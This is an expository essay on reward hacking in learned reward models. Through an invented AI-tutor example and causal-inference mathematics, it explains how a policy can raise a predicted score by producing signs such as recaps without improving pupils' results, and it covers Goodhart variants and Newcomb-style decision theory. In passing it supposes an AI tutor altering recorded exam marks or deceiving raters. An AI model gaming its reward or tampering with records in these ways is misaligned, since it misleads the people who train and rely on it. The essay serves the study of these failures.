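# Policies that learn to produce signs of good outcomes instead of causing them

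## Prediction, causation and learned rewards

Designers often train an AI system on a score computed by a second model, because the result they care about is too slow or too expensive to observe during training. The scoring model has learned to predict good results from features that accompany them, but only some of those features help cause the results. When training pushes the system towards the other features, the score rises without any improvement in the results.

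Suppose a company wants an AI tutor that raises pupils' exam marks. It has transcripts of several thousand sessions with human tutors, along with the marks each pupil gained afterwards, and it fits a model that predicts the gain from the transcript. Sessions that end with a tidy recap tend to precede larger gains, mainly because the conscientious tutors who write recaps also prepare, notice when a pupil is bluffing and go back over last week's mistakes. The company then trains its AI tutor to earn high predicted gains. Soon the tutor ends every session with a polished recap, and predicted gains rise, but the pupils do no better in the exam than before.

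The example is invented, but researchers do train tutors on predictions of this kind. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues trained a small language model to favour high-scoring tutoring replies (*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, 2025). The candidate replies came from human tutors and three language models. Each reply's score was the average of a student model's estimate of the chance that the pupil answers the next question correctly and GPT-4o's grade for teaching quality. On test dialogues, the predicted chance of a correct answer was 0.65 for the trained tutor, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors.

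Most of that rise came from setting smaller, more manageable tasks. Easier questions do make correct answers more likely, so the trained tutor had learned a way to cause the predicted outcome. Only a test with real pupils could show whether its replies also help them learn. Scarlatos and colleagues did not run one, and name this as their main limitation. Two human annotators ranked the trained tutor's replies as more likely to succeed, on average, than those of GPT-4o or the human tutors, but the annotators barely agreed with each other (a rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

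Other tutors learn partly from a judge. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (Tio, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) describes a line of work that rewards tutors for some mix of simulated students' progress and handcrafted qualities such as withholding the answer. If the judge reads only the transcript, it can't reward anything that doesn't appear there.

### How a learned reward works

A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is one point whenever the temperature is near its target. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to make actions that earn reward more probable. For a language model, the situation is usually a prompt and the action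 is the whole response.

The thermostat's reward comes straight off a thermometer. Nobody can write down a comparable formula for a helpful answer, so designers train a reward model, a learned function that scores responses in place of the real outcome. In the most common method, raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, supplies the link between choices and scores. It gives each item a hidden strength and sets the probability that one item wins equal to its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength of a response y is e raised to the power r(y), the probability becomes

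P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three gives about 0.95. Adding ten points to every response's score changes no prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. Training adjusts r to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the raters' choices. This loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores well below. Once the reward model is trained, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Designers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

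Outcome reward models, as Lambert describes them, learn from labelled successes and failures instead of comparisons. They train on examples such as right and wrong answers to maths problems, and estimate the probability of success. The company's predictor of exam gains is similar. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a further shift towards models that write a critique before they grade, and towards explicit rubrics. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, designers don't need a learned predictor.

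Training a predictor favours any feature that improves its predictions. If recaps accompany larger gains in the data, giving recaps a higher score lowers the loss, whether or not the recaps caused the gains.

### Seeing and doing

When a barometer reads low, a storm is likely, but pushing the needle down won't bring one on. Low air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm, so the reading predicts the weather without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* (2001) surveys theories on which a cause is something that can be manipulated to change its effect. On these theories, the needle's position does not cause the storm.

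The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes the two cases. P(Y | a) is the probability of Y among instances where a occurs. P(Y | do(a)) is the probability of Y under an intervention, in which someone sets a from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) uses structural causal models, the standard way to make this exact. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and random noise. In the barometer example, pressure is noise alone, the needle is pressure plus noise, and the storm is a function of pressure and noise. An intervention on the needle replaces the needle's equation with a constant. The equations for pressure and the storm don't change, so the chance of a storm stays the same.

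Air pressure is a confounder here: a factor that influences both the feature and the outcome and so makes them correlate. Confounders do their damage when nobody has recorded them. Write c for the confounder's value, and suppose that no other confounder is at work. Then

P(Y | a) = Σ P(Y | a, c) P(c | a)

P(Y | do(a)) = Σ P(Y | a, c) P(c)

where both sums run over the values of c. The two lines differ only in their weights. Seeing a recap in a transcript shifts the weight towards conscientious tutors, because they write most of the recaps. Making a tutor write one leaves the proportion of conscientious tutors exactly where it was.

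Random assignment makes the weights equal. Suppose the company flips a coin before each session to decide whether the human tutor should write a recap. If the tutors comply, careless and conscientious ones write recaps equally often, so P(c | a) equals P(c), and the difference in average exam gain between the two groups estimates the effect of a recap. Randomization removes confounding from every source, including those nobody thought of, but only for the feature it assigns. The association between exam gains and the tutor's patience, for example, remains as confounded as before.

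Without an experiment, the data may not show which of two correlated things causes the other. Miller and colleagues imagine a company that screens programmers by their contributions to open-source software. Skilled people may contribute more, or contributing may make people skilled, and the company would see a correlation either way. Applicants who contribute more because of the screening become better programmers only if contributing builds skill. Miller and colleagues call adaptation to a scoring rule "improvement" if it raises people's true quality on average, and "gaming" if it does not.

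In the same notation, the evidential value of an action, E[Y | a], is the outcome to expect on learning that the action was taken, and its causal value, E[Y | do(a)], is the outcome to expect if someone makes the action happen. A rational agent should maximize the first according to evidential decision theory and the second according to causal decision theory. An action is diagnostic if it is evidence of a good outcome but does not cause it. Similarly, a sign is a feature that raises the predicted chance of a good outcome, although producing it does not raise the real chance.

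A score built on such a feature can still do some good. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the score depends only on an effect of quality, never on a cause, yet people who chase the score improve. This happens when changing the effect and a real cause together takes less effort than changing each separately. For example, an AI tutor might find it easiest to recap a pupil's own mistakes after first drawing them out, which may well teach the pupil something. It could write a stock recap without drawing out any mistakes. Whether recaps are merely a sign of a good outcome therefore depends on how the policy comes to produce them, as well as on the causal relationships in the original data.

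There is also a choice of outcome to make. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply causal reasoning to the question of what makes a rater approve. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon. Expertise influences both the answers that a rater sees and the rater's verdict, so it is a confounder, and a reward model fitted to everyone's choices may credit jargon with an appeal that it lacks for lay readers. Assigning prompts to raters at random, instead of letting them write their own, breaks the link between expertise and the answers seen. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that observed associations have a causal meaning if three conditions hold:

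- Each recorded choice is the one that the rater would make when given that prompt and those responses.
- No unobserved factor influences both the texts and the choice.
- Every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

A feature that causes a rater to approve may not cause the outcome the rater cares about. Suppose raters like recaps, and a flawless experiment confirms that adding a recap makes them approve more often, but the recap may still do nothing for the pupil.

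### Three neighbouring failures

Reward hacking, in its broad sense, is any gain in score without a gain in what the designers want. Producing signs of good outcomes is one form of it. Other forms involve no confounder, such as exploiting a bug in the scoring code that rewards an empty answer. Some researchers define the term more narrowly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a definition that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024, under which the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs when the policy that is best by the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. By that definition, an AI tutor that adds a harmless recap is not hacking, since its pupils do as well as before. It starts to hack once the recaps take so much time from teaching that pupils do worse.

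Tampering interferes with the instrument that records the outcome. A tutor with access to the school's database could alter the marks, and the recorded gains would then rise along with the score. Writing recaps doesn't change the exam or the marks, so anyone who checked them would see the true results. Only the prediction is wrong. Pushing a barometer's needle may seem like tampering because a barometer is also an instrument, but it records pressure, and the outcome being predicted was the storm. Tampering would mean falsifying the record of storms.

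A policy that deceives a rater on purpose would need some internal representation of the truth, and it would have to choose a response because that response leaves the rater with a false belief. The recap tutor needs neither. Training made recaps more probable because they scored well, and it would have done the same to a policy with no information about raters. The transcripts might look identical in both cases, but a deceptive policy should drop the recap where it cannot fool anyone, for instance where the rater already has the exam results. A policy that learned the recap as a habit should keep giving it.

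### The causal variety of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these collapses into four types by what breaks the link between the measure and the goal.

| Variety | What breaks the link | How it might look in a tutor |
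|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is the goal plus noise, so high scores are partly luck | The top-scoring sessions are good, but less good than their scores |
| Extremal | Optimization reaches a region where the old relation no longer holds | Recaps grow longer than any in the data and exhaust the pupil |
| Causal | Someone intervenes in a way that bypasses the goal | The tutor writes recaps without the diligence that used to lie behind them |
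| Adversarial | Another agent, with aims of its own, reacts to the measure | A firm selling tutors pads its sample transcripts with recaps |

Learning to produce signs belongs to the causal variety, which depends on the difference between selecting for a sign and intervening to produce it. A school that hires human tutors who already write recaps will tend to get good tutors, but if it orders its current tutors to write recaps, it will get recaps and not necessarily better tutoring.

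Manheim and Garrabrant subdivide the causal variety by where the actor intervenes. In metric manipulation, the actor changes only the measure. The recap tutor does this, and so does the teacher in their own example, who changes grades, so the category includes tampering as well as producing signs. The actor may instead intervene on an intermediary between goal and measure. For example, if pupils who have learned sound confident, and confident talk raises the predicted gain, a tutor can coach its pupils to sound confident. The actor may also intervene on a shared cause, as when a teacher trains general test-taking skill and so weakens the correlation between two tests. This kind of intervention may benefit the goal itself, at least for a while.

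Any of the other varieties can occur together with the causal one. Regressional error is present whenever a prediction is imperfect, and a policy that has begun to write recaps may go on to write absurd ones. With regressional error alone, a higher score still means a better expected outcome, but the improvement is smaller than the score suggests. Extremal failure begins only outside the ordinary range. Causal failure begins with the first recap, even when the recap is of ordinary length and the session is ordinary. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model therefore guards better against extremal failure than against causal failure. It limits how far the policy can shift towards recaps, but nobody learns anything from the recaps it still allows.

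Causal Goodhart overlaps even more closely with the adversarial variety. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the story, possibly apocryphal, that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In such a "cobra effect", an authority rewards an agent according to a measure, and the agent raises the measure through a cause the authority overlooked. They list this as adversarial but also describe it as a form of causal Goodhart. Training a policy against a reward model has the same structure, even if the policy starts with no aims opposed to the designers'. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, argues that "adversarial" is too broad a category and notes that it is defined in terms of agents, while the regressional and extremal varieties are defined statistically. Because the adversarial category is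 defined by who acts and the causal one by how the link between measure and goal breaks, a case can easily fall under both, as does a policy that writes empty recaps for reward.

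## How a predictor comes to reward signs

A policy can learn to produce signs of good outcomes instead of causing them even when every step of its training goes to plan. The company's predictor may fit the human tutors' sessions well, and training may raise the predicted gain. But the AI tutor then combines behaviours in ways the human tutors did not, so some of the patterns the predictor learned from their sessions no longer hold.

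Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) argue in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* that training on logged ratings favours texts with a high evidential value, which is the average rating among the people who happened to read them. The designers want texts with a high causal value, which is the average rating if everyone in the population read them. Confounding makes the two values differ. For example, people who use hate speech are more likely to read hateful posts and more likely to rate them well. A company that uses ratings to train hate speech out of a model will therefore find high ratings on some hateful posts.

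The outcome is the reader's approval in that example and the exam gain in the tutor example. The same algebra applies to both, but the confounders may be quite different.

### The tutor example in numbers

Four quantities describe a tutoring session, each measured as the difference from its average. All the noise follows a normal distribution.

- U is the tutor's conscientiousness. It has variance 1, and nobody records it.
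- S is the amount of recapping. It equals U plus noise of variance 0.5.
- C is the amount of practice the pupil does. It has variance 1 and is independent of U.
- Y is the exam gain. It equals 2C + 3U plus noise.

S does not appear in the equation for Y, so recaps do nothing for the pupil. But the predictor has no access to U, and S is the next best thing. Conscientiousness contributes 1 of the 1.5 units of variance in S, so the best estimate of U is two thirds of S. Putting that estimate into 3U gives 2S. A regression on enough sessions therefore finds

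predicted gain: E[Y | C, S] = 2C + 2S

while the causal value is

E[Y | do(C, S)] = 2C.

The fit is sound. Without recaps as an input, the predictor's error would include all the variance that conscientiousness contributes to exam gains, which is 9. Using recaps cuts that error to 3. A team that checks the predictor on fresh sessions by the same human tutors will correctly find that recaps make it more accurate.

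The weight on a feature such as recaps also grows with how reliably it indicates a good human tutor, so an AI tutor gets more reward for copying a more reliable sign. If the noise in S has variance v, the weight on recaps is 3/(1 + v), which is 2 in this example and approaches 3 as the noise disappears.

Now let the policy optimize. Suppose that practice costs it C²/2 and recaps cost it 0.25·S²/2, where a cost is anything that holds the policy back. It maximizes

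2C + 2S − C²/2 − 0.25·S²/2.

Each behaviour increases until the penalty for a little more of it equals the added reward. Practice reaches that point at C = 2, and recaps reach it when 0.25·S = 2, so S = 8. The predicted gain is 4 from practice plus 16 from recaps, or 20 in total. If the AI tutor is average in everything else that U stands for, the real gain is 4, all of it from practice.

The penalties above have the same form as the standard penalty for drift, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If a behaviour is normally distributed around zero in the starting model, with variance s², the penalty for moving its average to m without changing its spread is m²/(2s²). A given shift is therefore penalised less if the behaviour already varies a lot in the starting model. Those above correspond to a variance of 1 for practice and 4 for recaps. Doubling the penalty halves both behaviours, which leaves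 a predicted gain of 10 and a real gain of 2. The real and false parts of the gain shrink in the same proportion, so four fifths of the predicted gain is still false.

In this version, recaps waste effort but don't crowd out practice. They do crowd it out when the tutor's total effort is fixed. Suppose the tutor has 10 units of effort, a unit of practice takes 1, and a unit of recapping takes 0.25. A unit of effort then raises the predicted gain by 2 if it goes to practice and by 8 if it goes to recaps. The policy therefore puts all its effort into recaps and reaches S = 40, with a predicted gain of 80 and a real gain of 0. Putting all of it into practice would have produced a real gain of 20.

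Among the human tutors, even S = 8 would be more than six standard deviations above average. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) observed the same drift. Optimizing a wrongly learned reward took their policies outside the training data, where predicted rewards were high but true rewards were low. In the tutor example, distance from the training data only makes the error bigger.

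The predictor still gives weight to practice after all this. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, study the same arrangement, in which some features cause the outcome and others only correlate with it, and the correlated ones carry information about an unobserved cause. They examine what happens when people change their features to get a better prediction. If people change only causal features, and these are independent of the unobserved cause, the mix of features changes but the expected outcome for given features stays the same. If people change the correlated features, the expected outcome for given features changes too, because people who started with different features can end up with identical ones. Collecting more data on the altered features doesn't reveal which features people started with.

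### Why a feature can predict without helping

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that if two events correlate, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a travelling theatre troupe, whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted one night in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on the others. Each actor's overall chance of illness is then 0.17, but on nights when the leading man is ill, the leading lady's chance is 0.43. Once we know whether the food was tainted, learning that the leading man is ill doesn't change the leading lady's chance of illness. In Reichenbach's term, the food "screens off" one illness from the other.

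Conscientiousness screens off recaps from exam gains in the same way. If the company recorded conscientiousness (U), a regression would give a weight of 2 to practice, 0 to recaps and 3 to conscientiousness. Recording a noisy measure of U would reduce the weight on recaps but not remove it. Suppose the transcripts also show punctuality, which equals U plus its own independent noise of variance 0.5. The weight on recaps falls from 2 to 1.2, but punctuality also gets a weight of 1.2, so an AI tutor that displays one unit of each earns a reward of 2.4 for them. If the company then deletes the recaps from its data, the weight on punctuality rises to 2.

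A feature can also be a consequence of the outcome. Tutors may end a session early because the pupil has mastered the topic, and then short sessions will correlate with large exam gains. An AI tutor that learns from this correlation may stop early with pupils who have not mastered the topic. Text often relates to its label in this way. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review, where the star rating reflects an opinion that also shapes the words. Editing the words afterwards does not change the reviewer's opinion.

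How cases are selected for a dataset can create a correlation between two variables even when neither causes the other and they share no cause. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, horror will predict a high rating in the dataset even if it doesn't among films in general.

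The company could easily make the same mistake. Suppose recaps have no effect, and half of all pupils do well with or without one. Recaps go out by email with a link for reporting exam results, and families pleased with the results are more likely to click it. Out of 100 families with recaps, 40 of the 50 whose child did well report the result, but only 10 of the other 50 do. The company telephones families without recaps and reaches half of those whose child did well and half of the rest. In its records, 80% of pupils with recaps did well, compared with 50% of those without. User feedback on language models is skewed in a similar way. Wang, Pan and colleagues point out in *CausalRM* that people mostly give feedback on responses they feel strongly about, so a reward model fitted to clicks, copies and upvotes learns from an unrepresentative sample.

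Trends over time can also create misleading correlations. The encyclopedia describes a puzzle from the philosopher Elliott Sober in which sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries. The two are correlated, although nothing seems to connect them. If recaps became more common while examiners became more generous, the company's logs would contain a similar correlation. Comparing sessions within the same term would remove most of it.

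Real features rarely fit a single structure. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, a shopping site predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. People who buy books may also be both more upbeat in their reviews and more generous with their votes than people who buy clothes. The correlation between enthusiasm and votes is then the sum of the effect enthusiasm has on votes and a link that exists only because both depend on what people buy.

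Veitch and colleagues show that training a predictor to ignore a feature requires a different statistical penalty depending on whether the feature's correlation with the outcome comes from a common cause or from the outcome shaping the text. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) has the same goal but instead separates causal from non-causal factors inside the reward model.

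### When the failure occurs

University admissions supplied an early example. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, note that the number of books in a pupil's home correlates strongly with success at school. Books are fairly cheap, so parents who know that an admissions office counts them can fill an attic with unread ones. The example meets four conditions, which the recap tutor meets as well:

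1. In the data, the sign correlates with the outcome, over and above what the other recorded features already convey.
2. The policy can produce the sign without whatever normally goes with it.
3. Producing the sign is cheap, compared with causing the outcome, for the reward it brings.
4. The policy gets its score before anyone sees the outcome, or without anyone ever seeing it.

A sign can add information even when the predictor has access to the real cause, if the predictor measures that cause badly. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a reward model with this problem. A hidden variable, user engagement, influences both the quality of a response and its length. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measure of quality. Length has no effect on preference in the simulation, but the fitted reward still gives it a positive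 weight, so a policy can raise its reward by padding an answer without changing its content. The causal structure was built into the simulation, so the result confirms the logic but doesn't show how common the problem is in deployed reward models, although automated measures of quality are always noisy and length is always easy to count.

Some features of a transcript are hard to produce without the outcome they indicate. A transcript can't truthfully show that a pupil solved five new problems unaided unless the pupil did so. An AI tutor might choose easy problems, but it can't get the credit without giving the pupil something to solve. It can, however, praise the pupil's progress even if the pupil has made none.

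In Hardt and colleagues' model, a classifier gives accepted applicants a score of 1 and rejected ones −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2. A rejected applicant will change features whenever a change that secures acceptance costs less than 2. Some features stay informative because faking them would defeat the faker's purpose. A spammer can make a message look innocent by removing the link to malware, but the link was the reason for sending it.

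When the tutor has a fixed amount of effort to spend, the policy favours the behaviour with the most weight in the predictor per unit of effort. That ratio is 8 for recaps and 2 for practice. The policy would turn to practice only if each unit of recaps took more than 1 unit of effort, four times what it takes now. Quadrupling the noise in the sign S lowers its weight from 2 to 1, but recaps still earn twice as much per unit of effort as practice.

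*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that policies become verbose and adopt deferential formatting because these behaviours are easier to learn than better reasoning. Trial and error finds them quickly, and they need only a small change from the starting model. The explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation of results from many systems, which differ in much besides how easy each behaviour is to learn.

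The condition about timing matters because recaps would earn nothing if the company could reward each session with the exam gain it really caused.

### Confounding and features that vary together

Two different faults can lead a predictor to reward recaps, and they respond very differently to more data.

The fault in the tutor example is confounding, and more logs of the same kind won't remove it. Suppose there is a second world where recaps really work. The exam gain there is 2C + 2S plus noise, the variance of the noise is 3 units larger than in the original example, and practice and recaps vary exactly as before. The logs from the two worlds are then statistically identical, with the same average gain for every combination of practice and recaps and the same scatter around that average. Yet a tutor with C = 2 and S = 8 produces a real gain of 4 in the original world and 20 in the second.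 A company with a billion logged sessions can estimate the misleading weight more precisely than a company with a thousand, but it is no better able to tell which world it is in. To find out, it would have to measure conscientiousness or decide at random who writes recaps.

The other fault can occur without a hidden factor. Suppose that going over last week's mistakes raises the exam gain by 4 and recaps have no effect. The transcripts show both behaviours, but every human tutor who does one also does the other, so any two weights that add up to 4 will predict the logged gains equally well. A fitting method that penalises large weights will give about 2 to each. An AI tutor that writes recaps without going over any mistakes will then get a predicted gain of about 2 and a real gain of 0.

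More data can fix this fault if some of it shows one behaviour without the other. A handful of sessions with recaps and no review of mistakes might be enough. If tutors nearly always combine the two, the predictor will eventually learn the difference from ordinary logs, but slowly. In a linear regression with two features, a correlation of 0.9 multiplies the number of sessions needed for a given precision by about 5, and a correlation of 0.99 multiplies it by about 50.

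Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's conditions for interpreting preference data causally separate the same two faults. One condition, that there are no unobserved influences, rules out confounding. Another, called positivity, requires that every combination of prompt and responses can appear, which rules out features that always vary together. Language data can't realistically meet positivity in this form, because almost every text in a dataset occurs only once. A reward model has to generalize from features that many texts share, so the useful requirement is latent positivity, which means that every combination of the relevant underlying features has some chance of appearing. Latent positivity fails when tutors always combine recaps with a review of mistakes, because recaps then never appear without the review.

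A confounder can also turn into a missing combination. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, the medical experts who like jargon also ask niche questions, so the prompt partly reveals their expertise. If it revealed their expertise completely, expertise would no longer be hidden, and a reward model could learn that jargon pleases people who ask niche questions. But it would have no examples of a lay reader with a niche question, such as a patient with a rare disease, and would presumably recommend jargon there too. Assigning prompts to raters at random would supply lay readers' verdicts on niche answers. It would not help if the accurate answers in the data were also the ones full of jargon, because every rater, expert or not, would then see accuracy and jargon together. In their experiments, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrate how naive reward models fail and find that models designed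 with the causal structure in mind are more robust.

Lin and colleagues tested how a badly confounded predictor affects a policy. They used data from an experiment in which people read randomly assigned texts about the Hong Kong protests of 2019–2020 and rated, from 0 to 100, how far the United States should support Hong Kong. To imitate strong confounding, they copied the data and reversed the sign of every response, as if the most persuasive texts had attracted only hostile readers. They then trained a small language model, Llama 2 7B, against an outcome predictor fitted to the reversed data, and had GPT-4 compare its texts with those of a model trained in the same way on the original data. Across 600 pairs, the model trained with the confounded predictor did significantly worse.

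Since the reversal turns every good text into a bad one, the experiment can't show how much harm ordinary confounding does. It does confirm that optimization doesn't tend to correct the predictor's mistakes. GPT-4 was also a rough judge, but the human annotators were no better. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4's agreement with individual annotators was 0.22, and the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.17.

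On the original, randomized data, the outcome predictor predicted an average response of 25.0 for the policy trained against it, slightly better than the 24.8 for a model that had only learned to imitate the texts. A more reliable estimate, which also used the randomized responses, put the trained policy at 22.3 and the imitator at 24.5. This result is more surprising because random assignment had ruled out confounding by the choice of reader. Lin and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difficulty of predicting such complex responses from the texts. Their predictor was a linear regression on categories of words, which is a crude guide to what persuades people. A predictor can still fail to learn the right relation between text and response, even when random assignment makes it possible to learn.

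### Gaming, improvement and causal knowledge

The distinction that Miller and colleagues draw between gaming and improvement rests on a counterfactual. A person with features x responds to a scoring rule f by changing them to Δ(x). The improvement that f brings about is

I(f) = E[Y(Δ(x)) | x] − E[Y],

where Y(Δ(x)) is the outcome that the same person would have after the change, and the first term is an average over everyone's starting features. If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming.

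Keeping the person fixed matters because a person's starting features are still evidence about that person after the features change. Suppose a human tutor has average practice and S = 1.5. The best estimate of this tutor's conscientiousness is 1, so the expected exam gain is 3. If the tutor raises S to 9.5 to get a higher prediction, the predicted gain rises from 3 to 19, but the expected real gain is still 3. This tutor was already better than average before adding any recaps. If we compared tutors who recap a lot with tutors who don't, we would attribute that difference to the recaps.

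By this definition, the recap tutor's behaviour can count as either improvement or gaming. With separate costs for practice and recaps, the real gain rises by 4, so the score encourages improvement even though four fifths of the predicted gain is false. With the fixed budget, the real gain does not rise at all, so the same score encourages gaming. The definition classifies scoring rules by whether people end up better on average, not by how far the score exaggerates or how much effort people waste.

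The result can change a lot if practice and recaps affect each other's cost. Suppose that writing recaps makes the tutor think about what the pupil got wrong, which makes practice easier to set and lowers the total cost by 0.25·C·S. The policy then chooses about 5.3 units of practice and 13.3 of recaps, and the real gain is 10.7 instead of 4. If recaps get in the way of practice and raise the total cost by the same amount, the policy chooses no extra practice, and the real gain is 0. The predictor is identical in both cases, so nobody could tell from its weights alone whether it will do any good.

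Miller and colleagues prove that any general method that takes ordinary data and always finds a scoring rule that encourages improvement, if there is one, would also have to solve a problem of causal discovery. Their software company sees a correlation between open-source contributions and skill but doesn't know which causes which. The company could give the method its data, name skill as the outcome, and specify that applicants can change their contributions without effort but can change anything else only with prohibitive effort. If contributing builds skill, some scoring rule will make applicants more skilled, and the method must find one. If skill leads people to contribute, changing contributions cannot affect skill, and the method must report failure. Its answer therefore reveals the direction of causation. Repeating this for every pair of directly connected variables reveals the direction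 of every causal link, which observational data alone do not in general determine.

The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change in the cause raises the average value of the effect. This assumption is usually reasonable but can fail. If contributions made half of applicants more skilled and the other half equally less skilled, and nobody could predict which, contributions would affect skill, but changing them would not raise the average.

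The theorem applies to methods that work for every outcome and every set of costs. A single company can still get lucky, as it would if recaps made practice easier. Miller and colleagues also stress that they have not shown causal inference to be impossible or even especially hard. The designer needs causal knowledge and can legitimately get it from experiments or expertise. A teacher supplies this knowledge by writing a rubric that rewards practice and ignores recaps, and the tutor will benefit if the teacher is right. Raters' approval is a less dependable source, since raters who like recaps because good tutors write them are making the same mistake as the predictor.

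## Whether judging by results removes the problem

The AI tutor's recaps earn rewards only because the company scores each session before the pupil sits the exam. The company could instead wait and reward the exam gain itself. This removes most of the problem if the policy tries its own responses and is trained on their real results. Records of other people's results are less reliable, and even a policy's own records can mislead if they omit information the policy acted on. The debate between evidential and causal decision theory helps explain why.

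### Newcomb's problem

The best-known disagreement between the two theories concerns Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player can take the opaque box alone or take both. Beforehand, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, calculates the evidential values:

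One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the opaque box. If the million is there with probability p, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

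Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right. Evidentialists point out that people who take one box usually leave richer. Causalists reply that each of those people could have left with another $1,000.

The AI tutor's recaps are evidence only that training rewarded recaps. An evidentialist who knew this would agree with a causalist that writing them is useless, so we can judge the recaps without settling this dispute.

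### Scoring the action or scoring the result

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, analyses an agent whose only aim is a high score from an overseer. The overseer cares about some quantity U in the world, such as the money won. After the agent takes action a, the overseer may make an observation o, and it then pays the agent its estimate of U. It can calculate the estimate in two ways:

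Evidential overseer: r = E[U | a, o]

Causal overseer: r = E[U | do(a), o]

The agent faces the same choice when it works out what payment to expect. It can maximize E[R | a] or E[R | do(a)], where R is the payment. The system as a whole therefore contains two decision theories, and they may conflict.

Suppose the overseer opens the boxes and counts the money. The observation then settles U, and knowing the action adds nothing, so both kinds of overseer pay the same amount. An evidential agent expects

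E[R | a] = E[ E[U | a, O] | a ] = E[U | a].

The last step uses the law of total expectation: the average of the estimates one might hold after learning more equals one's present estimate. For a causal agent, the same derivation with do(a) in place of a gives E[U | do(a)]. The agent's own theory therefore determines what it does.

Now suppose the overseer never finds out how much money there was and knows only which boxes the agent took. The payment is then a function of the action, f(a), which equals E[U | a] for an evidential overseer and E[U | do(a)] for a causal one. The action causes the payment, and nothing else influences both, so

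E[R | a] = E[R | do(a)] = f(a).

Both kinds of agent choose whichever action has the highest f. An evidential overseer pays $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Even a causal decision theorist will take one box, because that causes the larger payment. A causal overseer who thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty pays $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, so either agent will take both.

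| Basis of the payment | Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Theory that the behaviour follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed result | Causal | Evidential | Causal |
| Observed result | Causal | Causal | Causal |
| Observed result | Evidential | Evidential | Evidential |
| Observed result | Evidential | Causal | Evidential |
| Action alone | Causal | Evidential | Evidential |
| Action alone | Causal | Causal | Causal |
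| Action alone | Evidential | Evidential | Evidential |
| Action alone | Evidential | Causal | Causal |

A reward model that scores a response before anything has happened belongs in the lower half of the table. How it calculates the score determines the policy's behaviour, and better causal reasoning in the policy won't help. A policy that accurately represented recaps as useless would still write them if doing so maximized the score.

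Oesterheld also describes a dilemma for an overseer who favours causal decision theory. Once the agent has acted, even causal decision theorists accept that E[U | a] is the most accurate estimate of U. But rewarding the agent by that estimate gives it evidential incentives, so the overseer can't always have both an accurate estimate and the causal incentives they want. Training a reward model to minimise prediction error selects for the accurate estimate.

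In one respect, a fitted reward model is worse than the evidential overseer in this analysis. The overseer knows everything the agent knows and estimates what this agent's action indicates, while the company's reward model estimates what the same action indicated when human tutors took it.

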